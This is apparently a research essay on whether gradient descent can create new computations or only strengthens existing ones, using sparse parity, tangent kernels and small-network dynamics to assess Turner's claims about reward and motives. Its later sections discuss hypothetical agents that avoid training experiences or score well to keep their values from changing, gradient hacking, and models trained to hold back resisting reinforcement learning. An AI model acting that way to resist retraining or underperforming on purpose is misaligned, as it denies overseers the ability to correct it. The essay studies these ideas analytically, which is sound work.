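One input determines the label in the 37th-input example, but *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies a problem in which no single input gives any information about the label. In this problem, called sparse parity, each example is a string of n random bits, written as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner does not know which k. With k = 2, the label is +1 when the two hidden bits agree and −1 when they differ. If a guess at the hidden set is wrong by even one bit, the product of the guessed bits has zero correlation with the label, so a nearly correct guess predicts the label no better than a completely wrong one.

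A ReLU neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. If all its weights are 1, the neuron is active when more bits are +1 than −1. This is a majority vote in which the hidden bits count no more than the others.

Suppose the hidden bits are numbers 3 and 8. Barak and colleagues use a simple loss, minus the label times the output, for which the push on weight i is the average of the label times x_i, counting examples where the neuron is inactive as zero. For weight 3, the label times x_3 is x_3 × x_8 × x_3, which equals x_8 because the square of x_3 is 1. The neuron is active only when +1s are in the majority, so x_8 is more often +1 than −1 on those examples, and the average is positive. The same reasoning holds for weight 8. For any other weight, such as weight 5, the three bits are all different, and the product x_3 × x_5 × x_8 averages to almost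 zero.

With 101 bits, the exact formula gives a push of about 0.040 on each of the two relevant weights and about 0.0004, in size, on each of the other 99. For n bits of which k are relevant, the ratio between these sizes is (n − k)/(k − 1). The first gradient therefore distinguishes the hidden pair from the other bits, even though whether the neuron is active has exactly zero correlation with the label when k is even.

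One neuron cannot express the parity, so Barak and colleagues also prove a result for a two-layer network. Its neurons start in pairs with opposite outgoing weights, which cancel, so the untrained network outputs zero for every input. With batches of roughly n^k examples, the hidden bits nevertheless emerge in one step, and further training can make the error arbitrarily low.

The proof needs special starting weights and huge batches, but in experiments the result held under much broader conditions. Barak and colleagues trained fifteen network configurations on strings of up to 30 bits with k up to 4, using three loss functions (cross-entropy among them) and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, there was a learning rate at which training solved the problem in at least a fifth of the runs. Typically accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. Training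 was building the computation long before the outputs visibly changed, since the weights moved steadily throughout the flat stretch. The timing of the successes is also evidence against a random search, which is most likely to succeed at the very beginning. In a million trials, Barak and colleagues saw no early successes.

### How quickly the signal fades

The same formula shows where this stops working. The gap between the relevant and irrelevant pushes shrinks as

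n^(−(k−1)/2)

up to constants. For n = 100 this is about 0.1 when k = 2 but only 0.001 when k = 4, and for k = 10 it is a billionth. The relevant bits do still stand out in an exact gradient. With 101 bits and k = 4, their pushes are 32 times as large as the others. But those pushes are only about 0.0004, and in practice the gradient is an estimate from a batch, whose random error falls with the square root of the batch size. A signal a hundred times weaker needs about ten thousand times as many examples.

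There are about 3.9 million ways to choose 4 bits out of 100, so in principle a few dozen labelled examples contain enough information to identify the right set. If the labels contain no errors, ordinary linear algebra can recover the set quickly.

The obstacle is that gradients are averages. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Michael Kearns proved no algorithm can efficiently learn parities of arbitrary size from statistical queries, that is, from approximate averages over the data. Full-batch gradient descent learns from such averages. Abbe and Sandon sharpen the limit for sparse parities. If the gradients contain a little noise and the network is of reasonable size, gradient descent can learn a random k-bit parity in polynomial time only if k stays constant as the number of input bits, n, grows. Different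 parities are uncorrelated, so no starting weights put a network near more than a small share of them.

But Abbe and Sandon also prove that gradient descent on one example at a time can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, and so can learn parities, if it starts from weights built for the purpose. Since those weights in effect encode the learning algorithm, the theorem mainly shows that parities are not impossible for all gradient training, and gives no reason to expect ordinary training to learn them.

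In an earlier paper, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), Abbe and Sandon tested ordinary training on 13-by-13 grids with each square black or white at random. They labelled each image by whether its number of black squares was even or odd. A network with three hidden layers learned the labels of its 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Exact gradients towards the desired output on every training image led the network to produce those outputs, but it did not acquire the computation that generated the labels.

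Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, work out when a hidden target becomes detectable at all. They consider learners whose first layer stays as it is when the noisy gradient reads zero. Below a certain threshold, different targets are all compatible with a reading of zero at every step, so the learner can make no progress towards the right one. For sparse parity, in the case where the neurons start with non-negative weights, the threshold is roughly

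(number of examples) × (effective variety of the neurons) = n^(k−1)

With n = 100 and k = 4, the product must be about a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. "Effective variety" means roughly how many distinct functions it takes to approximate everything the neurons compute at the start. A network with more varied neurons can learn from a noisier gradient. This gives Turner some support, because what a gradient can find depends on what the network already computes, even when none of those computations is the target.

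Starting weights can matter even when the target is a single known function. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) studies one such function, the parity of all the bits. A two-layer network can learn it in a polynomial number of steps if each first-layer weight starts at +1 or −1. If the weights are drawn from a bell curve instead, noisy gradient descent stays at chance for any polynomial number of steps. Abbe and colleagues trace this failure to the first gradient, which is almost identical to the one the network would get if the labels were coin flips. The success with ±1 weights also depends partly on what the network contains before training. With enough such neurons, some weighted sum of their outputs already gives the parity, and training the output weights alone is enough to find it.

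Gradient descent can fail on parities without being stuck in a dip from which every direction leads uphill. Furman and colleagues show this with tree tensor networks, a simplified kind of model that combines its inputs by multiplication along the branches of a tree. From any point that is not optimal, these models have a path to lower loss that never goes uphill. But on the parity of n inputs, there is a half-learned solution around which the loss is extremely flat. Very roughly, a step of length ε lowers the loss by at most ε^(n/2), so with 40 inputs a step of 0.1 would lower it by at most something like 10^−20. Gradient descent can therefore fail to reach a better network even when such a path leads there, because the slope at the start is too slight to use.

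These results count against a more general claim Christiano made in the same exchange. He called the fact that one model gets a lower loss than another "a strong prima facie and mechanistic explanation" for why gradient descent learns it. Turner objected that this explains why an outcome should happen but omits the chain of causes that would produce it. Turner was right about this, because a network that computes the parity of 50 bits out of 100 has a far lower loss than one that guesses, yet ordinary gradient descent will not find it. Gradient descent will find the network when the parity involves only 2 bits, and Barak and colleagues explain the chain of causes in that case.

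### From parities to words

Whether GPT-3's case is more like 2 bits or 50 depends on whether text has simple patterns that a network can learn first. Abbe and Sandon suggested in 2018 why natural data usually does, using images as an example. The objects in a photograph correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A randomly initialised network is likely to compute something slightly related to that pixel, which gives training a starting point, whereas a large parity has no such intermediate stages.

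Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derive the corresponding stages for text. They analyse a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, in which a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on earlier ones. They start it with weights close to zero and train it to predict the next token with ordinary cross-entropy loss. At the first step, the main change is in the output weights, which move towards a table of how often each token follows each other token:

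B_ij = P(i) × P(j | i) − P(i)/V

Here P(i) is the frequency of token i, P(j | i) is how often token j follows it, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The weights that control what information attention passes along start to change appreciably at the second step, once this table exists to build on, and the weights that control where attention goes do so at the third.

Im and colleagues tested the formulas on a three-layer network trained on simple children's stories. The table linked "red" to "truck" and "balloon". A second statistic, which compares the words that tend to come before each token, grouped "happy" with "sad", "excited" and "scared". A third, based on the wider context, tied "fish" to "pond" and "lake". The formulas stayed accurate for longer than the theory guarantees. After 30 passes through the data, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights (1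 means the same direction) was at least 0.9. It was above 0.7 after 100 passes, by which time the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. The same patterns appeared early in the training of Pythia-1.4B, a full-scale language model with public checkpoints, and gradually gave way to richer ones.

Training can also build mechanisms this way. An induction head is an attention circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, prove that a simplified two-layer transformer learns one, because the gradient on its attention weights encodes how much information tokens carry about each other, with the largest entries marking which tokens depend on which. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) shows that three gradient steps are enough in another simplified setup,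 each on a different weight matrix. The first step stores associations between tokens, without which the later steps could not find the right attention pattern.

This answers perhaps half of Christiano's question, because he was contrasting statistical association with meaning, and a table of which word follows which is far from thinking about fish. Still, grouping "happy" with "sad" because they play similar roles already goes beyond counting neighbours, and the network started without any such grouping. The formulas of Im and colleagues describe only early training, so the rest of the route to whatever GPT-3 does with meanings still has to be inferred. But Christiano's reason for thinking that there should be no such route on Turner's original account no longer holds.

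### What this leaves open about motives

The strict premise about computations is therefore hard to maintain. Training can create a computation that was absent, provided a small first step towards it lowers the loss enough to be detectable in a noisy gradient. Defenders of the premise can reply that some raw material was present all along, either in a majority vote that depends slightly on every bit or in weights that start near zero and grow. This reply preserves the premise's wording, but only if "already present to some degree" can describe a network that outputs zero for every input.

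These results fall well short of showing that supervised training will produce a desire for low loss. For parities and word associations, researchers could calculate the first step and check that it helps, but nobody in this debate has done the same for a motive. The calculation would have to show that a network's loss on the training text would fall if its parameters shifted so that it steered its outputs very slightly towards making its own loss small. A trace of knowledge about fish makes "pond" more likely in the right places, but it is much harder to say which word a trace of wanting low loss would make more likely, beyond what the network's knowledge of the text already does.

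Such a motive may also be more like a parity than a word association. It requires a representation of the network's own loss and a link from that representation to the network's outputs. If each is useless without the other, having just one is like knowing three of four hidden bits, and the gradient does not push the network towards the missing part. A model trained on a lot of text about machine learning might already have the representation for other reasons and lack only the link. Even then, the motive would have to compete with whatever else lowers the loss on the same text, and in the experiment with black and white squares, memorising the training images was enough.

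## The case that the premise survives inside the network

Supervised training can make a model produce outputs it would almost never have sampled, but it may do so only by strengthening processing the network already has. Every update starts from the current weights, even when the target is exact.

Turner's notes to his 2022 essay suggest this view. In the footnote he quoted to Christiano, he describes gradient descent's changes as local and "dependent on the existing weights through which the forward pass flowed" (the forward pass is the computation from input to output). In the note about the wolves and the bear, he calls the slogan that reward reinforces existing thoughts "ultimately a claim about how updates depend on the existing weights". Both points hold for any gradient, so if they support the premise about computations, they support it for pretraining as much as for reinforcement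 learning.

At the end of the same note, Turner writes that the neural tangent kernel gives the local mapping from gradient directions to behaviours, and that the kernel's eigenspectrum determines how learnable each behaviour is. He adds that the spectrum seems to adapt to the task, so a network learns faster along dimensions similar to those it has already acquired.

### The neural tangent kernel

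A network uses the same parameters for every input, so a training step on one example also changes its outputs on others. The neural tangent kernel measures how much. For each input x, one can list the slopes of the network's output f(x) with respect to every parameter. Baratin, George and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, call this list the tangent features of x. The kernel for two inputs is the dot product of their lists:

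k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

A small step on x changes the output on x′ when the kernel is large, but leaves it almost unchanged when the kernel is zero.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use the kernel to split a single training step into factors. If the model trains on input x_u with target y, its log-probabilities on another input x_o change by approximately

−η × A(x_o) × K(x_o, x_u) × G(x_u, y)

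Here η is the learning rate. A accounts for the softmax and depends only on the model's current probabilities for x_o. K is the kernel, now a matrix because the model has many logits. G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, which for cross-entropy is p − y, the supervised push with its sign reversed.

For a single token, the target appears only in G. A policy gradient builds G from a sampled token and its advantage instead, but K is the same if the weights and input are the same. This is the best argument that the premise survives. Replacing rewards with fixed targets changes the error that training sends into the network, but the network's weights still determine what that error can change.

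Ren and Sutherland illustrate the split with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 raises the probability of "4" for that image. It also raises the probability of "4" for a similar-looking 9, where that label is wrong, but has little effect on predictions for digits that look quite different. Over many steps, the network comes to give "9" extra probability when the image is a 4. The labels contain no information about this resemblance, so the spillover comes from how the network processes images.

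The kernel also determines how fast a network learns. Any change in the outputs across a set of inputs is a sum of independent patterns, the kernel's eigenfunctions, each with a number called an eigenvalue. Baratin and colleagues show that one small step moves the outputs along pattern j by

−η × λ_j × (the part of the loss gradient that lies along pattern j)

The eigenvalue λ_j therefore determines how fast the network learns that pattern. If the kernel stayed fixed, a pattern with a hundredth of the eigenvalue would take about a hundred times as long to learn, and a network would never learn a pattern with an eigenvalue of zero. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses the term "spectral bias" for the tendency to learn large-eigenvalue patterns first.

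*Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) proves that the kernel stays fixed in infinitely wide networks, but in real networks it changes. Baratin and colleagues tracked it in a 19-layer image network trained on small photographs. By the time the network classified its training images perfectly, the kernel's average eigenvalue had grown more than a hundredfold. The largest eigenvalues grew fastest, and the top 40 out of 1,000 came to account for over 70 percent of the total. The kernel also became more similar to the pattern of class labels. *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (2021) describes such alignment as ubiquitous in practical networks and shows that it speeds up training. Because of this adaptation, which Turner mentions, learning something makes related things quicker to learn.

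In fine-tuning, the kernel changes much less. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changes in size during fine-tuning but hardly in direction, with a cosine similarity to the starting kernel above 0.99. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by treating fine-tuning as regression with a constant kernel, adding a regularisation term to keep the approximation accurate. If this is right, pretraining largely determines which behaviours a model can learn quickly during fine-tuning, and exact targets do not change that. The argument does not apply to pretraining, which starts from a random kernel and reshapes it.

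The kernel measures how sensitive a network's output is to changes in its weights, not what the network already computes. Before its first step, the network that found the 37th input had all its weights at zero and ignored every input. But the slope of its output with respect to each weight was the corresponding input, so its kernel was far from zero. The kernel therefore supports Turner's claim that updates depend on existing weights, but it does not show that training can strengthen only processing that is already under way. Supporting that stronger claim would require cases in which the gradient vanishes because the processing is missing.

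### Backpropagation through one weight

Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes a network's gradient, working backwards from the output one layer at a time. Neural Networks and Deep Learning's *How the backpropagation algorithm works* gives the formula for a single weight:

gradient = a_in × δ_out

The gradient for a weight is the activation of the neuron that feeds it multiplied by the error at the neuron it leads to, meaning how fast the loss changes as that neuron's total input changes. To find the error at a neuron inside the network, backpropagation multiplies each outgoing weight by the error at its far end, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by the slope of the neuron's activation function.

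Suppose the target token has a probability of 0.001, so the error at its logit is −0.999. A hidden neuron feeds that logit, and nothing else, through a weight of 0.5. An input neuron with activation 3 feeds the hidden neuron, whose activation function has a slope of 1. The gradient on the weight between the two neurons is

3 × 0.5 × (−0.999) ≈ −1.5

If the input neuron is silent, the first factor is 0 and so is the gradient. The gradient is also 0 if the hidden neuron's outgoing weight is 0, because that makes the second factor 0. In both cases the weight does not change, even though the dataset supplies exactly the right token and the error at the output is as large as before.

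The formula does not include the weight's own value, so a weight of zero can change immediately if its input is active and an error reaches its other end, as happened with the 37th input. A missing connection therefore does not prevent learning by itself. Suppose a hidden neuron responds to mentions of fish but has no effect on the output. The weights leading into it have no gradient at first, but its outgoing weight to the logit for "pond" does, because the neuron is active and there is an error at the logit. If the neuron is often active when "pond" is the target, training will make that weight nonzero, and error can then flow back through it to improve the fish detector. The gradient disappears completely only when the detector is inactive and its connections are also missing.

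### Two weights in a row

The smallest network in which this can happen has a constant input of 1 and two weights, and its output is f = w1·w2. Let the target be 1 and the loss be half the squared error, ½(1 − f)². Gradient descent changes w1 in proportion to (1 − f)·w2 and w2 in proportion to (1 − f)·w1, so for a given error, each weight's update is proportional to the other weight.

If the two weights start equal, they stay equal. Call their common value w, so that f = w². Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, w grows at the rate (1 − f)w, and the output therefore grows at the rate

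df/dt = 2f(1 − f)

This equation also describes the early spread of a rumour or an infection: growth is proportional to what is already there until little room remains. Starting from an output of f₀, the time needed to reach one half is

t = ½ ln((1 − f₀)/f₀)

If both weights start at 0.1, f₀ is 0.01 and the output reaches one half after about 2.3 time units. If they start at 0.001, f₀ is 0.000001 and reaching one half takes about 6.9 units. If they start at exactly zero, the output never moves, even though the target is still 1 and the error is as large as in the other two cases.

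The network's tangent kernel is w1² + w2², or 2f. If the weights start at 0.001, the kernel grows from 0.000002 to 2 as the network learns, a millionfold increase in learning speed.

The result depends heavily on how many weights the network multiplies together. The table gives the time to reach an output of one half when all weights start equal.

| Starting value of each weight | Output is one weight | Output is a product of two | Output is a product of three |
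|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 2.3 | 9.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 6.9 | 999 |
| 0 | 0.69 | never | never |

Turner's premise is wrong for a single weight but close to right for three. The starting size of a single weight barely affects how long it takes to learn. Starting a hundred times smaller makes learning take three times as long with two weights, and more than a hundred times as long with three.

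A head start matters even more when two mechanisms can produce the same output. Let the output be w1·w2 + v1·v2, with both w's starting at 0.001 and both v's at 0.1. The same error trains both pairs, and each weight grows in proportion to its current size, so the v's remain a hundred times as large as the w's. When the output reaches the target of 1, the v's supply 99.99 percent of it. The error is then zero, so the w's stop growing, even though they could have produced the target just as well. If the output were the sum of two single weights, starting at 0.001 and 0.1, both would grow by the same amount and finish at about 0.45 and 0.55.

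This fits Turner's remark to Matthew Gray that simpler habits leave little gradient for anything else, and here the training is fully supervised. The case resembles the dispute about motives, where many motives could fit one output.

### Dormant and active neurons

In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) extend this picture to whole networks. They study two-layer networks trained on squared error, with weights that all start very small. At any moment, a hidden neuron is either dormant, with weights so close to zero that it hardly affects the output, or active, with weights large enough to matter. Every neuron starts dormant.

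What the active neurons have not yet explained is the residual, the target minus the network's current output. Dormant neurons compete to match it. Kunin and colleagues measure how well each one does with a quantity they call utility:

U = average over inputs of (the neuron's output × the residual)

For networks with several outputs, the product is a dot product. Gradient descent turns each dormant neuron towards higher utility and makes it grow, faster when its utility is higher. Dormant neurons do not interfere with each other at this stage, because none is large enough to change the residual.

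A neuron becomes active when its accumulated utility reaches a threshold that depends on its starting size. The threshold is minus the logarithm of that size for two multiplied weights, and 1 less than the reciprocal of that size for three. These thresholds explain the pattern in the table. A simplified attention head multiplies value, key and query weights, so it belongs to the slower, three-factor class.

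Which neuron activates first therefore depends on how well it can match the residual, how quickly it turns toward that match and how large it was at the start. Weights that start larger can reach their target sooner even when they reduce the loss less. Suppose two unrelated inputs of equal variance each have their own pair of weights. The first pair starts with both weights at 0.001 and should reach a product of 1, while the second starts with both at 0.1 and should reach a product of 0.5. The second pair is halfway to its target after about 3.9 time units and the first after about 6.9, although learning the first would reduce the loss four times as much.

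Once a neuron activates, it grows quickly, and the active neurons together reduce the loss until they can reduce it no further. This changes the residual, and the remaining dormant neurons start to turn towards the new one. The loss stays flat while the dormant neurons grow, then drops sharply when one of them activates. Barak and colleagues saw a similar flat stretch before their networks solved sparse parity.

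Kunin and colleagues tested the theory on modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock, in this case one with 20 hours. They encoded each number as a pattern of three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, and trained a network with 18 hidden neurons on all pairs of numbers. The network learned the waves in order from strongest to weakest, and each neuron specialised in one frequency. Halving a wave's strength makes their lower bound on the time to learn it eight times as long, other things being equal.

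In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to a broader family of tasks. A group is a set of reversible operations that can be carried out in sequence, such as the rotations and reflections of a triangle. The network receives several operations in order and must predict their combined effect. Any such task breaks down into basic components called irreducible representations, much as a sound breaks down into pure tones. They show that, if newly activated neurons stay aligned with the component they have learned, a two-layer network with vanishingly small starting weights learns these components one at a time.

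The order in which the network learns the components depends on how strongly each one appears in the encoding of the inputs, and on its dimension. If all the components are equally strong, the network learns the simpler, lower-dimensional ones first, and this preference grows with the length of the sequence. What the untrained network happened to compute does not determine the order. This is a problem for the premise, because when all the components start equally weak, the data and the task determine what training strengthens.

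### How much of the premise is left

Cases of zero gradient exist but are easy to avoid. With two weights, the output never reaches the target only if the weights start equal in size and opposite in sign, or both at zero. These points form a line in the plane of possible starts, and random initialisation has essentially no chance of landing exactly on it. Training still works if only one weight starts at zero. Starting from 0.001 and 0, the network outputs 0, but it gets halfway to the target after about 7.6 time units, only slightly later than it would with both weights at 0.001. Kunin and colleagues use starts of this kind in the one setting where they prove that their theory matches gradient flow. In a simplified transformer, they deliberately set many parameters to exactly zero, where they stay throughout training, to make the mathematics tractable.

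Silent neurons are rarely completely silent. The sigmoid, a smooth activation function that runs from 0 to 1, still has an activation and a slope of about 0.000045 when its total input is −10, so training through such a neuron is very slow but not impossible. A ReLU neuron has a slope of exactly zero when it is off, but it receives no gradient only if it is off for every training example. Neurons also have biases, constants added to their total input. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* shows that the gradient on a bias equals the neuron's error, so the bias can change even when all of the neuron's inputs are silent, provided the neuron's slope and outgoing connections let some error through.

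A network can also gain new computations by combining those it already has. Marchetti and colleagues show by construction that a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, can compose a long series of operations by reusing a circuit that composes two. The number of neurons it needs does not grow with the length of the sequence, whereas the number a two-layer network needs grows exponentially. They do not prove that gradient descent finds this solution, though the weights of the recurrent networks they trained partly matched its structure. If training can find such combinations, a network may acquire an ability that none of its parts had, even though each part grows out of something already present. Turner allows for this in the revised essay, which describes training as joining a prediction about pizza to a routine for reaching into a pocket.

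Slow growth from a trace does reinforce what already happened, as far as the growth itself is concerned. In the two-weight network, the rate of growth is proportional to what is already there, and when two pairs of weights can do the same job, the larger pair ends up doing nearly all of it. A strict rule that only existing processing can grow would predict much the same behaviour over any realistic training time, at least where three or more small factors have to grow together.

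The description is much weaker as an account of which computations appear. A randomly initialised network contains a trace of almost anything its neurons can represent, so the presence of a trace does not explain why training strengthens one computation rather than another. In the equations of Kunin and colleagues, a small neuron also changes direction much faster than it grows. By the time it is large enough to affect the output, it may compute something quite different from what it computed at the start. Its growth can be called reinforcement, but its earlier change of direction is closer to building something new.

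The premise survives as a claim about speed. Training strengthens computations faster when they are already large and useful, even if the targets are exact. This claim is closer to Turner's revised position than to the sentence he deleted in November 2022. Turner now has to show that any trace of a motive in the network is so faint, or so poorly matched to the remaining error, that other computations remove the error first. Showing that the network has never acted on the motive is not enough, because a faint trace may still be present.

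The evidence for this version comes from small networks. The theory of dormant neurons covers only two-layer networks, and Kunin and colleagues note that real loss curves do not always show visible steps. The proofs in Marchetti and colleagues also assume vanishingly small starting weights, squared error and training on the full dataset at every step. Language models have many layers, train on cross-entropy and begin fine-tuning with very many features already active.

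None of these experiments involved a motive, so applying any of this to motives is a further inference. A desire for low loss could be a dormant computation in this sense, but nobody has measured its size in an untrained or pretrained network, or how well it matches the residual. Much would depend on how many parts were missing. If every part had to grow from a faint trace, including a way of judging which outputs would lower the loss, the three-weight column suggests that this would take a very long time. If only the link from that judgement to the outputs were missing, backpropagation would give the link a gradient immediately. The average update would be proportional to the average of the judgement's activation multiplied by the remaining error at the output. Training would therefore strengthen the link only if the judgement tended to favour the correct next token where the rest of the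 network still gave that token too little probability.

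## The case that supervised training reverses the argument

A stronger view is that exact targets reverse Turner's argument that a motive the model has never acted on gets no reinforcement. On this view, supervised training pushes hardest toward the target behavior the model does least, so if the training text shows someone acting on the motive, the model's failure to do the same makes the push larger. No single researcher is known for the whole argument. Its parts come from separate discussions of fine-tuning, of agents that avoid experiences that would change their values, and of what a model learns by imitation.

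### Pushing on what the model rarely does

Li, He and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that supervised fine-tuning "learns most aggressively from tokens that the model deems least likely". This follows because the supervised gradient pushes a target of probability p with strength 1 − p, whereas the average policy gradient for an exact-match reward pushes it with strength p(1 − p). For targets with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, the policy gradient pushes the likelier one about 90 times as hard, while the supervised gradient pushes the less likely one 11 percent harder.

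Saying that training pushes hardest on what the model does least is not quite right, though, because the same context can have many continuations in the data. If token i follows a context in a fraction q_i of cases, the average push on its logit is

q_i − p_i

If the model produces a continuation once in a thousand times and it appears equally often in the data, training doesn't change its probability on average. Training slightly lowers the probability of a continuation that never appears in the data. Supervised training therefore concentrates on what the model does too rarely compared with the data, and the reversed argument can apply only to motives that people or characters in the text act on.

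Outside data include a kind of token that rarely appears in a model's own samples. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning data with a model's own samples, using the probability of each token and the entropy of the model's prediction, which is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next. In the model's own samples, tokens either had a high probability or came at points where the model was unsure. The fine-tuning data also contained a large cluster of tokens at points where the model was confident of something else. Diao and colleagues call these "confident conflicts", and give the example of a model that would say "ball" but has to learn "truncated icosahedron". A policy gradient would hardly ever strengthen such a token, because the model would hardly ever sample it.

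### The agent that avoids the blueberry

Reinforcement learning also gives a learner some control over what it experiences. In his exchange with Christiano, Turner imagined an agent that has come to value raspberries after earning a reward of 1 for each one it got. It now faces a maze containing a blueberry, which carries a reward of 100. The agent understands its own training well enough to foresee that getting the blueberry would train it to pursue blueberries and leave it with fewer raspberries, so it stays out of the maze. The blueberry never enters its training data, so the expected update towards valuing blueberries is zero, however large the reward.

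Byrnes defended this kind of avoidance. An agent that explored everything would have to try dropping an anvil on its head and taking cocaine many times. Designers would presumably want an agent with enough foresight to decide against the anvil, and the same foresight would let it decide against the cocaine. Byrnes thought that if early training left an agent wanting to complete tasks, and the agent became clever enough to understand its situation, it might deliberately avoid cases where reward and task completion diverge, just as he avoids addictive drugs. But he was very unhappy about the prospect of agents locking in their values before those values are what their designers want.

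This kind of avoidance works only if such cases are rare. Another participant pointed out that an AI trained on human ratings could almost always do slightly better by working out what will please the rater, so it would learn the difference between earning reward and doing the task from nearly every task.

Another commenter objected that Turner's agent combines incompatible abilities. If it can predict how the blueberry will change it, it can presumably also predict the reward, and a planner that predicts a reward of 100 will pursue it. The commenter bet that EfficientZero, a relative of MuZero that plans with a learned model of its environment, would take the blueberry. A defender of Turner replied that efficient planners choose with the help of a learned value function, which may still rank raspberries higher. The commenter answered that EfficientZero also has a value function, but its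 updates would correct that function once planning revealed the larger reward. Nobody in the exchange ran the experiment. The objection seems right for a planner that adds up predicted rewards and already knows what the blueberry is worth. Turner's example requires an agent that judges foreseen outcomes by what it values now, as people often do when they turn down drugs.

In the same exchange, Turner granted that an agent forced to wirehead, meaning to collect reward by taking over the reward signal, would become a wireheader. He concluded that his claim was mostly about exploration and agents influencing their own training. Supervised training on a fixed dataset is much closer to the forced case. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, points out that the model's outputs in such training do not affect the data it will see next.

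Suppose the target behaviour is writing a particular passage, and the model gives its first word a probability of one in a million. Policy-gradient training would need about a million samples, on average, to produce that word once. Supervised training presents the word whenever the passage appears in the data, and lowering the word's probability further would only strengthen the gradient towards it. The model also cannot avoid the rest of the passage, because teacher forcing trains it on each word with the correct earlier words already supplied. *Exploration Hacking* reports that models trained to hold back often resisted change by reinforcement learning, whereas supervised fine-tuning on examples quickly reversed the behaviour, though this recovered abilities the models already had.

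An agent can sometimes protect its values by scoring well in training, as well as by avoiding experiences that would change them. A reader asked Byrnes why an agent that likes raspberries would not get blueberries on purpose, so that there would be nothing for training to correct. Byrnes answered that this depends on what the updates act on. If training compares whole policies at the end of each episode, much as evolution compares organisms, an agent can preserve its values by scoring well. If each experience strengthens particular values during the episode, getting blueberries makes the agent want them, so avoiding them protects its values better. A model trained on a fixed dataset cannot avoid the data, but it can still score well. If it already predicts the text correctly, training changes it very little, whatever its reasons for predicting it.

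### Text by people who have the motive

Fixed data matter for the dispute about motives because people wrote most of the text, and people act on motives. Turner could ask why a network early in reinforcement learning would happen to think about reward rather than about blue walls, since an agent learning from its own attempts has to produce such reasoning before reward can strengthen it. In pretraining, the text can supply the reasoning. Suppose a novel includes a student who chooses every essay topic by guessing what the examiner likes. The gradient raises the probability of the student's words wherever the model has underestimated them, whether or not the network has any motive to seek high marks.

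A theoretical result suggests that models learn more from imitation than the words they imitate. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an expert seems to be pursuing from the expert's behaviour. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of one such method, inverse Q-learning. A fine-tuned model therefore contains implicit token-level rewards that explain the demonstrations. When the researchers extracted these rewards and used them for further reinforcement learning, the models did better on instruction-following benchmarks.

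The recovered rewards evidently contain useful information, but they are weak evidence of a motive. Anyone can treat any language model's logits as estimates of long-run value and work backwards to a reward function that would make those estimates correct, even if the model has only memorised its training answers.

The argument also applies better to some motives than to others. Novels and web forums are full of people who want marks, money or praise, and a student who studies the examiner is seeking reward. Far fewer passages show a language model acting to reduce its own training loss. If the data contain almost no outputs that express a desire for low loss, then q_i is close to zero for those outputs and the gradient does little to raise their probability. A model could still come to want low loss by generalising from these human examples, but that is a further step that the size of the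 supervised push does not explain.

### Large pushes and shallow changes

A large gradient may teach the model very little. Diao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on correct mathematics solutions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its average on three mathematics benchmarks from 43.8 to 66.5 but lowered its average on three general benchmarks from 84.8 to 81.6. When they instead weighted each token's loss by the model's uncertainty, so that tokens contradicting a confident prediction counted for little, the model scored 65.5 on mathematics and 83.7 on the general benchmarks. Those tokens had apparently caused much of the general decline and contributed little to the improvement in mathematics. In a pilot experiment, leaving them out nearly eliminated the forgetting, although Diao and colleagues say that this cruder method makes learning the target subject less effective.

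They blame the damage on very large gradients, but that can be only part of the explanation. For a given target probability, the model's confidence in some other token changes the size of the push on the logits by a factor of at most about 1.4. It has more effect on where the push goes. If the model gives "ball" nearly all the probability, almost all the downward push falls on that word, and therefore on the processing that produces it, rather than being spread thinly over many words as it is when the probability is spread out.

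Wu and colleagues, who proposed multiplying each token's loss by its probability, argue that ordinary fine-tuning overfits to rare exact matches with the reference text. Focal loss, an older loss function, gives extra weight to examples a network finds hard. Their method gives such examples less weight, because they think memorisation is now a bigger problem for language models than failing to fit the data. One of their results fits this explanation. Ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 6.68 to 2.48 percent. The model also did slightly worse on a second competition set, but its average over all five mathematics benchmarks rose from 21.25 to 23.62.

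A shallow change can still spread widely. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) added 1,320 short texts, many of them bizarre, to the training of language models. Each experiment repeated one text for 20 to 40 consecutive steps. After training on a text that linked joy with the colour vermilion, the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

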